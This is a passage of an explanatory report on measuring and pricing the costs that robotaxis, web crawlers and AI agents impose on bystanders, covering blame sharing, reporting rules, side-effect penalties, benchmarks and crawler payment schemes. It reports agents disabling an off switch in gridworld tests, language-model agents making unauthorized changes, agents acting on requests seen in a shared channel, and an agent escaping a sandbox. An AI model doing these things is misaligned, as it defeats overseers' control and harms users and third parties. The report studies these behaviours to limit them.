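Suppose the robotaxi leaves after ten minutes and another immediately stops in the same place for ten more. Either stop alone would cause 12.5 vehicle-hours of delay, but together they cause 50. If either car had not stopped, there would have been 37.5 fewer vehicle-hours of delay. This is the car's *marginal harm*, the total harm minus what would have remained without that car. The two marginal harms add up to 75 vehicle-hours, 50% more than the actual delay.

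The gap between the sum of the marginal harms and the total harm can be much larger. Imagine a server that can handle 100 requests a second and eleven clients that each send 10 a second. Together they bring the server down, which costs its users $1,100. If any one client had sent nothing, the server would have stayed up, so each client's marginal harm is the full $1,100. The eleven marginal harms add up to $12,100, eleven times the actual harm.

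If a twelfth client also sends 10 requests, the overload gets worse, but each client's marginal harm drops to zero because the server would have failed even without that client's requests.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives shares that always add up to the total. Imagine that the clients arrive one at a time, and assign each one the harm that its arrival adds. A client's share is the average of this amount over every possible order of arrival:

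share of client i = average of [harm just after i arrives − harm just before].

With eleven clients, only the last to arrive adds harm. Each client is last in one-eleventh of the possible arrival orders, so each bears $100. With twelve clients, the eleventh to arrive brings the server down, and each client bears about $92. The two robotaxis would bear 25 vehicle-hours each.

Shapley shares can still look unfair. Suppose a scraper sends 60 requests a second and five ordinary users send 10 each. The total is again 110, and the server could have handled the load if any one of them had been absent, so each gets a sixth of the blame. That is 17% for the scraper, even though it sends 55% of the traffic. If it had posed as six clients sending 10 requests each, its combined share would have been six-elevenths, or 55%. Anyone using the method therefore has to decide what counts as one client.

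A Shapley division also requires deciding whether ordinary users count as causes. Someone who runs a free database for librarians may feel that librarians' queries come first, and that only the load beyond them can be to blame. Arithmetic can't settle that question, or whether the site's own mistakes count. The big bill at Read the Docs had two causes, a crawler's bug and the site's own outdated redirect. If neither alone would have cost much, the division would assign about half the bill to each.

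The calculation gets long, since 11 clients can form 2,048 groups and 30 can form over a billion, but averaging over a random sample of orderings of the clients is usually good enough. It is harder to find out how the server would have performed with each group, because it served only one of them.

Marginal harm is still the useful figure for a client deciding whether to hold back, and some pricing schemes use it for that reason. However, it cannot be used to divide a bill among clients.

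### What California counts

To apply the delay formula, a city needs to know how long each car blocked a lane and how much traffic there was. California has two official measures of stopped robotaxis, but neither provides both figures.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (2024) created a reporting category called the "stoppage event", a stop that involves outside help, even if only advice from remote staff. Companies report each stop of two minutes or more, and fleet totals and averages for stops of 30 seconds or more. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a newer measure from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had previously learned of such stops only through social media and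 the news.

The California DMV counts *immobilizations*, which its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as stops in an active travel lane after which somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely.

| | Stoppage event | Immobilization |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Anywhere, including at the curb | Active travel lane |
| Help needed | Any outside help, including remote advice | Retrieval, or a human driver on the spot or remote |
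| Minimum length | Two minutes for individual reports | None |
| Reports | Quarterly | Monthly |
| Count for December 20, 2025 | 1,593 | At most about 63, had the rule existed |

Only the stops that ended in a retrieval could have counted as immobilizations, so the choice of definition changes the count by a factor of about 25.

For each immobilization, the company must record the date and time, the coordinates, the vehicle's identification number and the road's speed limit. It must also record how many minutes the car stood there before a person drove it, what the company tried before that, and how the car was finally removed. Finally, it must say whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or a police or fire station, whether it interfered with an emergency scene, whether it stood on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck within 50 meters of each other.

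This measure leaves out a car that blocks a lane for half an hour while it waits for remote advice and then drives on, which is roughly what happened at many dark intersections during the blackout. It may also encourage companies to wait for remote staff to solve a problem instead of sending a driver, even if the wait is longer, because this avoids adding to the count of immobilizations. The count matters to companies because California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a 12-month summary of immobilizations with a first application to deploy driverless cars.

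The stoppage event has the opposite weakness, because it can overstate delays. The clock starts when the car stops, even if the stop is routine. A car that waits 90 seconds at a red light and then 40 seconds for advice has a 130-second stoppage event, but it delays people for only 40 seconds. Waymo did not say how many of its stops were in ordinary traffic. It objects that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be sure the car needed the help it got.

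The commission asks for useful details, such as whether the car blocked a bus, a bike lane or a crosswalk, but neither measure includes the number of people who had to wait. A city could estimate that number from the time, the place and its own traffic counts. But SFMTA complains that San Francisco has no access to the detailed reports on where and how long the cars stopped, because Waymo claims confidentiality.

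The California Public Utilities Commission left that dispute open in 2024. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, covers exemptions, permits and airports but not stoppage data. The DMV's rules also let companies black out what they consider confidential business information, so the same dispute could arise over immobilizations.

The city's own records are no substitute, because they depend on someone being on the street and choosing to call. Of the 42 incidents recorded on December 20, 32 were reported through 311, San Francisco's non-emergency line, and only three by transit operators. City staff recorded at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved a car, while Waymo knew of two.

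Phone records may be more reliable for measuring one kind of cost, public employees' time. According to Futurism's *Beta Tested*, San Francisco's transit agency created a category called "Driverless Car Incidents", and its calls to Waymo to resolve them have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024. Multiplying the number of calls by their average length and a dispatcher's wage would give the cost in dollars without any data from Waymo.

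### What server logs show

A website's owner has much better data, because the server normally records every request. A typical log entry gives the time, the network address, the name the visitor uses, the page and the number of bytes sent. Many servers can also log how long the page took to produce. The direct cost of a request is then roughly

(bytes sent × price per byte) + (processor time × price of processor time).

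Suppose a search page in a library catalog is 100 kilobytes and takes half a second of processor time. If bandwidth costs seven cents a gigabyte and a processor core costs four cents an hour, serving the page once costs about 0.0013 cents. A crawler that requests all of the nearly 1.8 million possible search pages would cost the library about $22.

That figure can be far too low, since it leaves out other people's waiting time. In the simple queueing model with one server, each additional request makes other requests wait for a combined total of

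s × ρ / (1 − ρ)²,

where s is the average time needed to answer a request and ρ is the share of capacity in use. With s at half a second, one more request costs the others one second in total when the server is half busy and 45 seconds when it is 90% busy. If a person is waiting for one in ten of the delayed requests and values the time at $20 an hour, those 45 seconds cost 2.5 cents. That is about 2,000 times the direct cost.

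Estimates of the direct cost can also be too high. A library that rents a server for $200 a month pays the same whether or not crawlers visit. If bots make 60% of the requests, an accountant might assign them $120 of the rent, but the library saves nothing by blocking them unless it can then rent a smaller server. The log omits the hours staff spend on the problem, which may well be the largest cost for a small institution.

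To assign these costs to anyone, the owner has to know who sent the requests. Suppose a site gets ten million requests a month. Three million carry the names of AI crawlers, four million clearly come from readers and search engines, and three million could be either readers or disguised scrapers. The AI share is then between 30% and 60%, and the owner can't narrow that range without identifying more of the senders.

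Disguised traffic also prevents us from dividing a joint harm among the clients that caused it, because the shares depend on how many clients there really are. A scraper that uses 100,000 home connections looks like 100,000 visitors making a few requests each. Signed requests would identify only the agents whose operators choose to sign them.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that the deployer, meaning whoever operates the agent and offers it to users, generally has access to everything the agent does, whereas a website's operator sees only the requests the site receives. The kettle agent appears as one harmless visit in each of 200 websites' logs, and only its deployer can see that all 200 visits belong to the same search.

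Chan and colleagues examine three ways to make agents more visible: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They call for more study before anyone adopts these measures, partly because the records could threaten users' privacy. To measure harm, a deployer could publish aggregate figures, such as the number of requests per completed task and the share that were retries, without revealing what anyone searched for. A deployer that keeps logs may still not know what is in them, and finding out can be expensive, as it was when OpenAI searched about 50 petabytes of records.

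### Costs that resist pricing

Some losses leave no record from which anyone could calculate a monetary cost. For example, a reader who gives up on a slow archive may never learn what was in it, and a volunteer who quits after a year of false bug reports may have had several reasons. Chan and colleagues call such impacts delayed and diffuse, and warn that even noticing them may take sustained attention over a long period.

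An ambulance delay leaves a clear record, but its cost is hard to work out. Suppose a regulator values preventing one death at $10 million. If the delay raises the patient's risk of dying by one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10,000. If it raises the risk by one in ten, as it might after a cardiac arrest, the expected loss is $1 million. For a broken wrist, the loss may be close to zero. The driver of a car stuck in the same queue loses time worth a few dollars.

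Researchers can estimate the risk added by an ambulance delay only by comparing many delayed patients with similar patients whose ambulances arrived on time. One patient's outcome is not enough, because a patient who dies after a 40-minute delay might have died anyway, and one who survives may have been lucky.

California's new form records whether a robotaxi blocked an emergency vehicle, but not for how long or who was waiting for help. San Francisco's dispatch records could supply the length of the delay and the type of emergency, and hospitals could supply the patient's outcome. Matching these records to the right robotaxi requires the time and place of each stop, which the city has been unable to get from Waymo's reports.

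## Can an agent be trained to limit what its exploration costs others?

Once somebody has an estimate of the harm, a designer can include it in the agent's reward. Suppose an agent polls a service, asking it repeatedly whether a result is ready. Each poll is worth 1 to the principal, but it slows the service for 20 other users and costs each of them 0.1. If the designer gives other people's losses a weight of w, the agent's reward for a poll is

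1 − w × 20 × 0.1 = 1 − 2w.

With w = 1, the reward is −1, so the agent stops polling. With w = 0.4, the reward is 0.2, so the agent keeps polling even though each poll causes a net loss of 1. Any weight above 0.5 makes it stop. Underestimating the harm has the same effect as choosing a low weight. If the designer sets w = 1 but thinks each user loses only 0.04, the reward is again 0.2 and the agent keeps polling.

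Training can make an agent give weight to the harm its exploration does to others. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) discusses taxes and tradable permits, which would impose this weight from outside. Most of the training methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns which actions earn more reward.

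### A limit on the average cost

Choosing w means putting a price on the harm. A designer may find it easier to say how much harm is tolerable. *Constrained reinforcement learning* trains an agent to

maximize average reward, subject to average external cost ≤ limit.

One way to enforce the limit is with a *multiplier*, λ. It does the same job as w, but it changes as the agent acts. The agent maximizes reward − λ × cost, and after every round

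new λ = old λ + η × (cost − limit),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises after a round that costs others more than the limit and falls after a cheaper one.

In the polling example, a limit of 0.5 per round allows one poll every four rounds, since each poll costs the users 2. If λ starts at zero and η is 0.1, each poll adds 0.15 to λ and each round without a poll subtracts 0.05. The agent polls four times in a row, which brings λ to 0.6 and makes the net reward for polling negative. After that it polls once every four rounds, as the limit allows (assuming it doesn't poll when the net reward is exactly zero).

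In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) use a rule of this form to supervise language-model agents, with λ multiplying the concerns of a group of automated overseers. They prove that if a high enough λ makes the agent safe, the long-run rate of bad outcomes stays within a chosen target, whatever situations arise. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the actual rates closely matched the targets.

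A limit on average harm doesn't control when the harm occurs, so a robotaxi fleet could stay within the limit and still block dozens of streets during one blackout.

### Penalties for changing the world

So far the designer has had to say what counts as harm. Research from 2018 to 2020 tried to avoid this by penalizing large changes of any kind. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to cross a room without breaking a vase. A flat ban on irreversible actions would protect the vase, but it would also stop an agent from breaking eggs for an omelette. They instead subtract a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh:

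reward − β × D(s, s′).

Here s is the state of the world after the action, s′ is a *baseline* state for comparison, D measures how far apart they are, and β is the weight of the penalty. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is

D(s, s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0),

where R(s, x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a world with 100 states, an action that makes 40 of them unreachable has a D of 0.4, and one that makes five unreachable has a D of 0.05.

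Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shorter route leaves the box stuck in a corner. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could restore the baseline state, was the same for both routes, so the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, it took the longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

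*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, considers goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed it, and a version from 2020 uses the formula

reward − λ × average over other goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could still achieve goal i after taking the action or after doing nothing, and λ is a fixed weight. Suppose there are three other goals, with values of 10, 8 and 6 if the agent does nothing and 10, 5 and 7 if it acts. The average change is (0 + 3 + 1) / 3, or about 1.33. Gains count as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and its designers would want to discourage that.

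The other goals don't have to resemble anything people care about. The 2019 experiments used random goals, and as few as five were enough. An AUP agent with a perfect model of its world avoided the side effect in all five gridworlds, while an ordinary learning agent failed in three. An AUP agent without such a model still disabled its off switch.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent earns rewards for some cells and should leave the green ones alone, although its reward doesn't depend on them. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty. Across four tasks, AUP caused about 28%, 75%, 63% and 39% as much disturbance as the algorithm without the penalty, and it earned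 less reward in only one task. When the researchers raised the weight of the penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving.

Both penalties protect bystanders less than these results suggest, because they measure what the *agent* can still do. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) justifies this approach by noting that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. But polling a service hardly affects the agent's future options, since the service recovers soon after the polling stops. The penalty could be close to zero while 20 people wait. An impact penalty is therefore better suited to preventing deleted records than wasted time, which often leaves no lasting change to measure.

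### When doing nothing does harm

The effect of an impact penalty also depends on its baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of the gridworlds Krakovna and colleagues built, the agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it. In the 2020 SafeLife tests, an agent penalized for any departure from the starting state usually earned no reward in the task where new cells appeared at random.

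Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted creates a different problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the conveyor belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that step.

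However, that rule never penalizes an agent for doing nothing. A robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane is doing nothing, so it gets no penalty for staying there, however long the queue behind it, and driving away could count as an impact. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar flaw with a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the driver did nothing, so an agent driving it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it. They suggest following the road as a better baseline, but say it is hard to define such a baseline for every task at once.

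A sensible default for a robotaxi might be to leave the lane at the nearest safe place. An agent that has locked a shared database would need a different default, such as releasing the lock.

A bad default can also undermine the multiplier λ. Overman and Bayati's guarantee requires that the agent eventually become safe as λ rises. If the car's cautious default is to stop in the lane, every ambulance it blocks raises λ, which makes the car more likely to stop.

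### Counting other people's gains and losses

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replaced the agent's own future options with other people's. In the simplest version, the agent finishes its task and others then act in the world it leaves behind. For its last step, the agent receives

a₁ × own reward + γ × a₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s).

Each V is one possible account of how well off others would be if they started from the final state s, and P(V) is the probability that it is correct. The factor γ discounts the future. The *caring coefficients* are a₁, which weights the agent's own reward, and a₂, which weights other people's prospects and corresponds to w in the polling example.

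In one experiment, two agents acted at the same time in a small simulated workshop, where each had to build a box and there was only one key. At every step, the considerate agent also received the other agent's reward, multiplied by a weight. With a weight near zero, it left with the key and scored −24, while the other agent was stuck and scored −123. Returning the key lowered its own score by 1 point and raised the other agent's by 90, so any weight above 1/90 made it return the key. With a weight above 1, it also let the other agent go first, which lowered its own score by a further 8 points and raised the other agent's by 8.

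Giving even a little weight to other people's losses prevents the most wasteful harms, where a small effort spares someone a large loss. The polling agent needs to give those losses much more weight because its principal gains half as much as the users lose.

Giving weight to one bystander can also harm another. In another example, the shortest path runs through a garden whose owner hates trespassers. The agent walks around the garden when it gives the owner a weight of 1, but at a weight of 10 it builds a fence at a cost of 50, which forces a third agent to take the long way too.

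The designer also has to decide how to combine different people's interests. In another example, the agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for the others. If the agent maximizes the average benefit, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If it considers only the worst case, it leaves the doll nearer to whoever is farthest away. If it loses reward for harming others but gains none for helping them, it leaves the doll where it was.

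In the experiments, the researchers knew what everyone wanted. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn what people want from observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they did not try to solve this problem. They also note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. A database server receives a librarian's urgent question and an idle visitor's question in the same form, so the agent has little information for weighing one against the other.

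### Who pays while the agent learns?

If an agent has to learn from experience what harms others, others have to suffer some of the harm first. The multiplier rule shows how much. While the polling agent makes its first four polls, the users lose 8, although the limit allows 2. In general, the harm above the limit adds up to

(λ at the end − λ at the start) / η,

which is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 here. With a more cautious-looking η of 0.01, the agent polls 34 times in a row and the excess is 51.

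The designer can remove this excess by starting λ at 0.6. The agent then waits three rounds before its first poll, so the burden of caution falls on the principal instead of the users. This works only if waiting is harmless.

The rule also depends on someone reporting each loss. An unreported loss counts as zero, which lowers λ and leads the agent to take more risks. Under this rule, λ would have fallen throughout the 83 days before OpenAI notified Australia of the Medicare breach.

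Learning an impact penalty also takes a lot of trial and error. In the 2019 AUP experiments, the version without a model acted at random for its first 4,000 episodes, and one of the gridworlds contained a human it could bump into. In SafeLife, the penalty took effect only after 1.1 million of the usual 5 million training steps, because the agent first had to learn how its actions affected the auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that it "can still make expensive mistakes during training".

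Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β in each gridworld, with 10,000 episodes per run, and chose the one that scored best on a measure the agent could not see. A designer could choose β this way on a real service only if they already had a measure of the harm.

The bystanders in these experiments were squares on a grid, so nobody was hurt. On a live service, 4,000 random episodes with one poll each would impose a total cost of 8,000 on the users in our example. An agent can avoid some of this cost by using information people have already provided, such as a published rate limit or a Retry-After header, rather than discovering the cost by overloading the server.

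### Practicing somewhere else

The most direct remedy is to run the trials where there are no bystanders. An agent can practice in a *simulator*, which imitates the world, in a *staging copy*, which duplicates a real service, or in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that it should not be able to leave. It can also learn from recorded data about past events.

*Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025) reports a successful example in which independent clients shared one quota. Ordinary exponential backoff produced many refused requests. New algorithms that also estimated congestion reduced these errors by 70% to 97%, but the whole job took 12% to 28% longer. The tests ran in emulation, with both recorded traffic and artificial workloads, and did not burden a live service. They used 800 requests, up to 1.6 times the planned capacity.

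Recorded data shows only the results of actions that somebody took. If a server has never been more than 60% busy, its logs can't show how long people would wait at 95%. Simulators also leave things out, such as the unfamiliar opponents that cut the profits of Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms.

To see how much such gaps matter, let e be the external cost of a bad trial, n the number of bad trials on real people during training, M the number of decisions after release, and g the share of those decisions that the agent gets wrong because the simulator was unrealistic. The total harm is

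e × (n + g × M).

Training the polling agent with 10,000 unwanted polls on a live service would cost users 20,000, while training it in a simulator would cost them nothing. But if the simulator-trained agent then polls wrongly in 1% of two million decisions, users would lose 40,000. The developer could first release the agent for 1,000 decisions and check the results, which would cost users about 20 and almost certainly reveal the error.

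A sandbox can also fail to keep the agent in, as happened in Anthropic's tests in 2026.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents can use copies of office software to measure side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes that the user authorized. A program then replays the agent's actions on a copy of the data and flags any other changes. In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint. Four of the 11 models tested also commented on a related internal ticket without being asked.

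The models completed 89.2% of the tasks and made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs. In about half of those runs, somebody outside the workspace could see the result, for example because the agent emailed the wrong person. The rate of unauthorized changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 completed almost the same share of tasks, but their rates were 7.5% and 23.9%, so a developer who looked only at task success would miss the difference.

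Many of these errors came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before acting. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. The benchmark measures whether a change was permitted, not whether it caused harm. Three human judges could not reach a clear majority on 28 of the 106 changes they reviewed, and the 11 models are no longer the newest.

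The same study used 115 of the tasks to test whether instructions help. One instruction told the agent to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named.

| Model | Runs with unauthorized changes | Runs with such changes visible to outsiders | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% → 5.2% | 12.2% → 0% | 95.7% → 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% → 12.2% | 15.7% → 3.5% | 93.9% → 80.0% |
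| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% → 7.0% | 14.8% → 1.7% | 97.4% → 84.3% |

The instruction worked, but it lowered the models' task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. Asking them to list their intended changes first reduced completion less, but clearly helped only Qwen. With both methods, the agent checks with its principal, who may approve something a stranger would object to.

A narrower instruction can interfere less with agents' work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examines agents that share resources and do each other unrequested favors. When told to edit only what their own task required, the agents stopped doing favors, and the resources' owners still completed all their tasks. Telling the agents to send requests only through an administrator was less effective. They obeyed, but other agents still acted on requests they saw in a shared channel.

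The evidence that more general appeals to kindness work is weaker. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) tested models in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another. Most models usually split the money equally. Changing the system instructions made some more or less generous but had no significant effect on others, including Claude and Llama. The game's instructions also specify exactly who will lose money and how much. An agent searching the web gets no such information about the people who run the sites, so its behavior in the game is weak evidence of how it would treat them.

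### Budgets for requests

An agent can also reduce its burden on others by skipping requests that don't help its principal. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made GPT-OSS-120B search the web for each of 500 questions. Its factual accuracy improved noticeably on 31% of them, stayed about the same on 58% and got worse on 11%. When GPT-5.5 could choose whether to search, it searched on 32% of the questions and scored 0.85, the same as without any searches. If it had chosen perfectly, it would have searched on 39% and scored 0.94.

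Models also often exceeded explicit budget limits. Wu and colleagues got better results from a small program that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether the model needs help. With searches allowed on 40% of questions, the program raised one Qwen model's score from 0.74 to 0.78. It does not predict the burden a search places on others.

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) set a hard cap on an agent's tool calls and showed it how many it had left. With a cap of ten calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average of 8.5 searches and answered 12.8% of a set of very hard questions correctly. With a cap of 100 and no count of remaining calls, it made 14.2 searches and answered 12.6% correctly. The first setup used 40% fewer searches with about the same accuracy.

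The saving came from the cap, however. With the same cap of ten and no display, the agent made only 7.9 searches, though it answered only 10.3% of the questions. The display helped the agent make good use of the searches it was allowed, which can mean more requests when the cap is high. In some tests, Liu and colleagues told the agent to keep searching whenever it tried to finish with calls left.

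A cap protects websites only if whoever sets it takes their costs into account. Liu and colleagues' measure of cost includes the model's computing and the fees for search and browsing tools, but not what the visited sites spend on answering requests. A page that is free to the agent therefore counts as free even when the site's server is under heavy load.

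## Can the costs be priced?

If a page is free, an agent has no reason to request it less often when the server is busy. Charging for the page would give the agent a reason, without anyone having to retrain it.

A *Pigouvian charge*, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a fee equal to the external cost of an action. A principal who has to pay it explores only when V ≥ c + E. In the kettle example, each check costs the site two cents. Adding a fee of that amount per check would cut the search from 63 sites to 13, which is the best number for everyone together.

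The fee has this effect no matter who receives it. Paying it to the site seems fair, but if the fee fully compensates the site for every request, the site has no reason to avoid waste. If crawlers had paid Read the Docs for every byte, it could have left its outdated redirect in place.

Ng and colleagues note that such a tax needs a central authority that can estimate the harm per unit quite accurately and make whoever causes it pay. The harm can change from minute to minute. A search page in the library catalog costs about 0.06 cents, including other people's waiting time, when the server is half busy and 2.5 cents when it is 90% busy, so no fixed fee is right for both.

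### When a cap beats a price

With *tradable permits*, an authority caps the total amount of an activity and lets agents settle the price of permits among themselves. A site might issue permits for 100 requests a second, and an agent that can wait until night could sell its permits to one with an urgent job.

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in 1974 when a cap is better than a price, given that the authority doesn't know exactly how much the activity is worth to those who do it. In a simple version for web requests, b is how fast the value of one more request falls as agents make more of them, d is how fast its harm rises, and σ² is the variance of the authority's error about the value. On average, a price does better than a cap by

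σ² × (b − d) / (2b²).

This is negative when d is larger than b, so a cap is better when harm rises steeply. If a site pays seven cents for every gigabyte, d is zero, and a fee of seven cents per gigabyte is right however much data the agents want. On a nearly full server, d is large, so a cap is better. Suppose the server can handle 100 requests a second and its owner sets a price that should attract 90. If 120 arrive, everyone waits, which a cap of 100 would have prevented.

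A site could also combine rate limits with payment. Cloudflare suggests that a nonprofit data provider might block callers who exceed its limit unless they pay, and use the money to cover the extra load. That would work well for bandwidth bills, but if the server is already full, the site would receive the money before it could add capacity.

### Bargaining over a crawl

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties could often settle such matters themselves. Suppose a crawler's owner gains $10 a day from crawling a site fast, which costs the site's owner $30. Crawling slowly would gain the crawler's owner $8 and cost the site's owner $5. If the crawler's owner has the right to crawl at will, the site's owner can offer $5 a day to slow the crawl. If the site's owner has the right to refuse, the crawler's owner can offer $6 a day for permission to crawl slowly, but can't afford the $30 for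 a fast crawl. The crawl is slow in both cases, and the right determines only who pays whom.

This result, the Coase theorem, assumes that bargaining costs nothing and that both sides know what they stand to gain or lose. Nobody will negotiate over the two cents that the kettle agent costs each site. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of Danish farmers and waterworks in which the theorem failed because its assumptions did not hold.

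Scheid and colleagues drop the assumption that both sides know their payoffs. In their model, two players each face a multi-armed bandit, and the first player's choices also affect the second player's payoffs. When the players cannot pay each other, the first player learns to do what is best for itself. If that choice is bad enough for the pair, their combined loss grows in proportion to time, by $23 a day in the crawling example.

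When payments are possible, the second player can search for the smallest one that works. The site could offer $5 a day for a slow crawl, then $2.50, then $1.25. The smallest payment that works is just over the $2 difference between the crawler's two gains. Once the site has estimated this payment for every option, it adds the payment to the option's cost and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm. If both sides use a standard optimistic algorithm, their combined loss over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero.

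With two options and a million rounds, the search would take about 316,000 rounds under the settings in the paper's main example. That might be feasible for a crawler that returns to one site millions of times, but not for the kettle agent, which visits once. The proof also covers only two players and assumes that the first nearly always takes the better deal. A crawler programmed by its owner to refuse good offers to push up the price would break that assumption.

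The theorem's conclusion that it doesn't matter who holds the right is also hard to accept in practice. If crawlers' owners held the right, anyone could start a crawler just to be paid to slow it down.

### A protocol that charges for harm

Ng and colleagues replace the bargaining with a rule. In every round, each agent reports how much it values each possible combination of everyone's actions, including the expected effects on its later rewards and payments. The protocol selects the combination with the highest total value, and each agent pays

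(the best total the others could have had without it) − (the others' total under the chosen action).

This is the *Clarke payment*. It equals the agent's marginal harm to the other participants.

Suppose a site has one crawl slot, which agent A values at 100 and agent B at 80. A wins and pays 80, because B could have had 80 without A. Now suppose the site also takes part, and any crawl would cost it 90. A's crawl still has the highest total value, 100 − 90 = 10, so A wins again. Without A, the best choice would be no crawl, so A pays 90, the amount the site loses. But the money goes to whoever runs the protocol, not to the site.

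That seems unfair, but it keeps the reports honest. If the site received A's payment, it could profit by claiming a loss of 99. Without the payment, claiming 99 gains it nothing, and claiming more than 100 would stop the crawl, which would save the site 90 but cost it 100.

If a crawl would really cost the site 120, no crawl takes place. A pays nothing, but the site pays 100 to avoid the crawl, because A could have gained 100 if the site had not taken part.

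Ng and colleagues give a similar example, in which a seller has to pay to keep her own goods, and suggest two fixes. The first is that nobody pays when nothing happens. If A and the site are the only parties and the loss is 90, A would then pay 90 and the site would receive 100. Somebody else has to supply the other 10, which is the entire gain from the crawl. The second fix is to buy the right from its owner and then auction it, which also needs a subsidy.

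The paper proves that reporting honestly is an agent's best strategy if all the others do the same and everyone knows exactly how the environment works. It calls such assumptions "extreme". In one of its examples, a treasure is worth 100 to one agent and 90 to another. If the first subtracts the 90 it expects to pay and the second subtracts nothing, they report 10 and 90, and the treasure goes to the agent that values it less.

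The paper also proves that nobody loses by taking part, provided that no reported value is negative. Harm is a negative value, so the guarantee doesn't cover the site. We could rewrite the site's values as 120 for no crawl and zero for a crawl. No value is then negative, and the site gains 20 by paying 100 to prevent a crawl, since no crawl is worth 120 to it. But this treats the crawl as the default, which gives the crawlers the right to crawl. Somebody has to decide who holds the right before the protocol can start.

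### What websites charge

Cloudflare's default settings now do much to determine whether AI crawlers and agents can access pages on much of the web. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of websites use Cloudflare's network, and that it has blocked AI training crawlers by default on new domains since July 2025. Its September 2026 default, which blocks training crawlers and agents from pages with ads, also covers existing free customers who haven't changed their settings, The Next Web (2026) reports. If bargaining were free, the default would hardly matter. But many owners of small sites will never bargain, so the default may well settle the outcome.

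Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes how a site can sell access to crawlers. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with the status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The crawler can accept by repeating the request with that price in a header, or it can state the most it will pay in its first request. Cloudflare bills the crawler's operator and pays the site. A crawler without a billing account can't pay, so choosing to charge it has the effect of blocking it.

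Rijo (2026) reports in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* that the scheme was still in closed beta in November 2026, with a minimum price of a tenth of a cent per page. That price would cut the kettle agent's search from 63 sites to 44, and a price of one cent would cut it to 18. But a million paid requests at the minimum would earn a site only $1,000, minus Cloudflare's undisclosed share. Cloudflare has not named any crawler that pays.

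Something Inc., a web agency, repeats a Cloudflare figure of over a billion 402 responses a day and adds that nobody has published how much money these responses earn. A 402 response asks for payment but doesn't mean anyone paid. Cloudflare's *The next step for content creators in working with AI bots* announced that any paying Cloudflare customer could send one, with a message, to a bot it blocks, so many may simply be refusals.

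A refusal that asks for payment can reduce a site's load even if no one pays. Stack Overflow's *Beyond block or allow* (2026) reports that some bots kept sending requests to the programming site after an ordinary refusal (code 403) but stopped when the site switched to code 402, "Payment Required". The article gives no figures, and in the podcast it is based on, Stack Overflow staff still only hoped that the bots' operators would pay.

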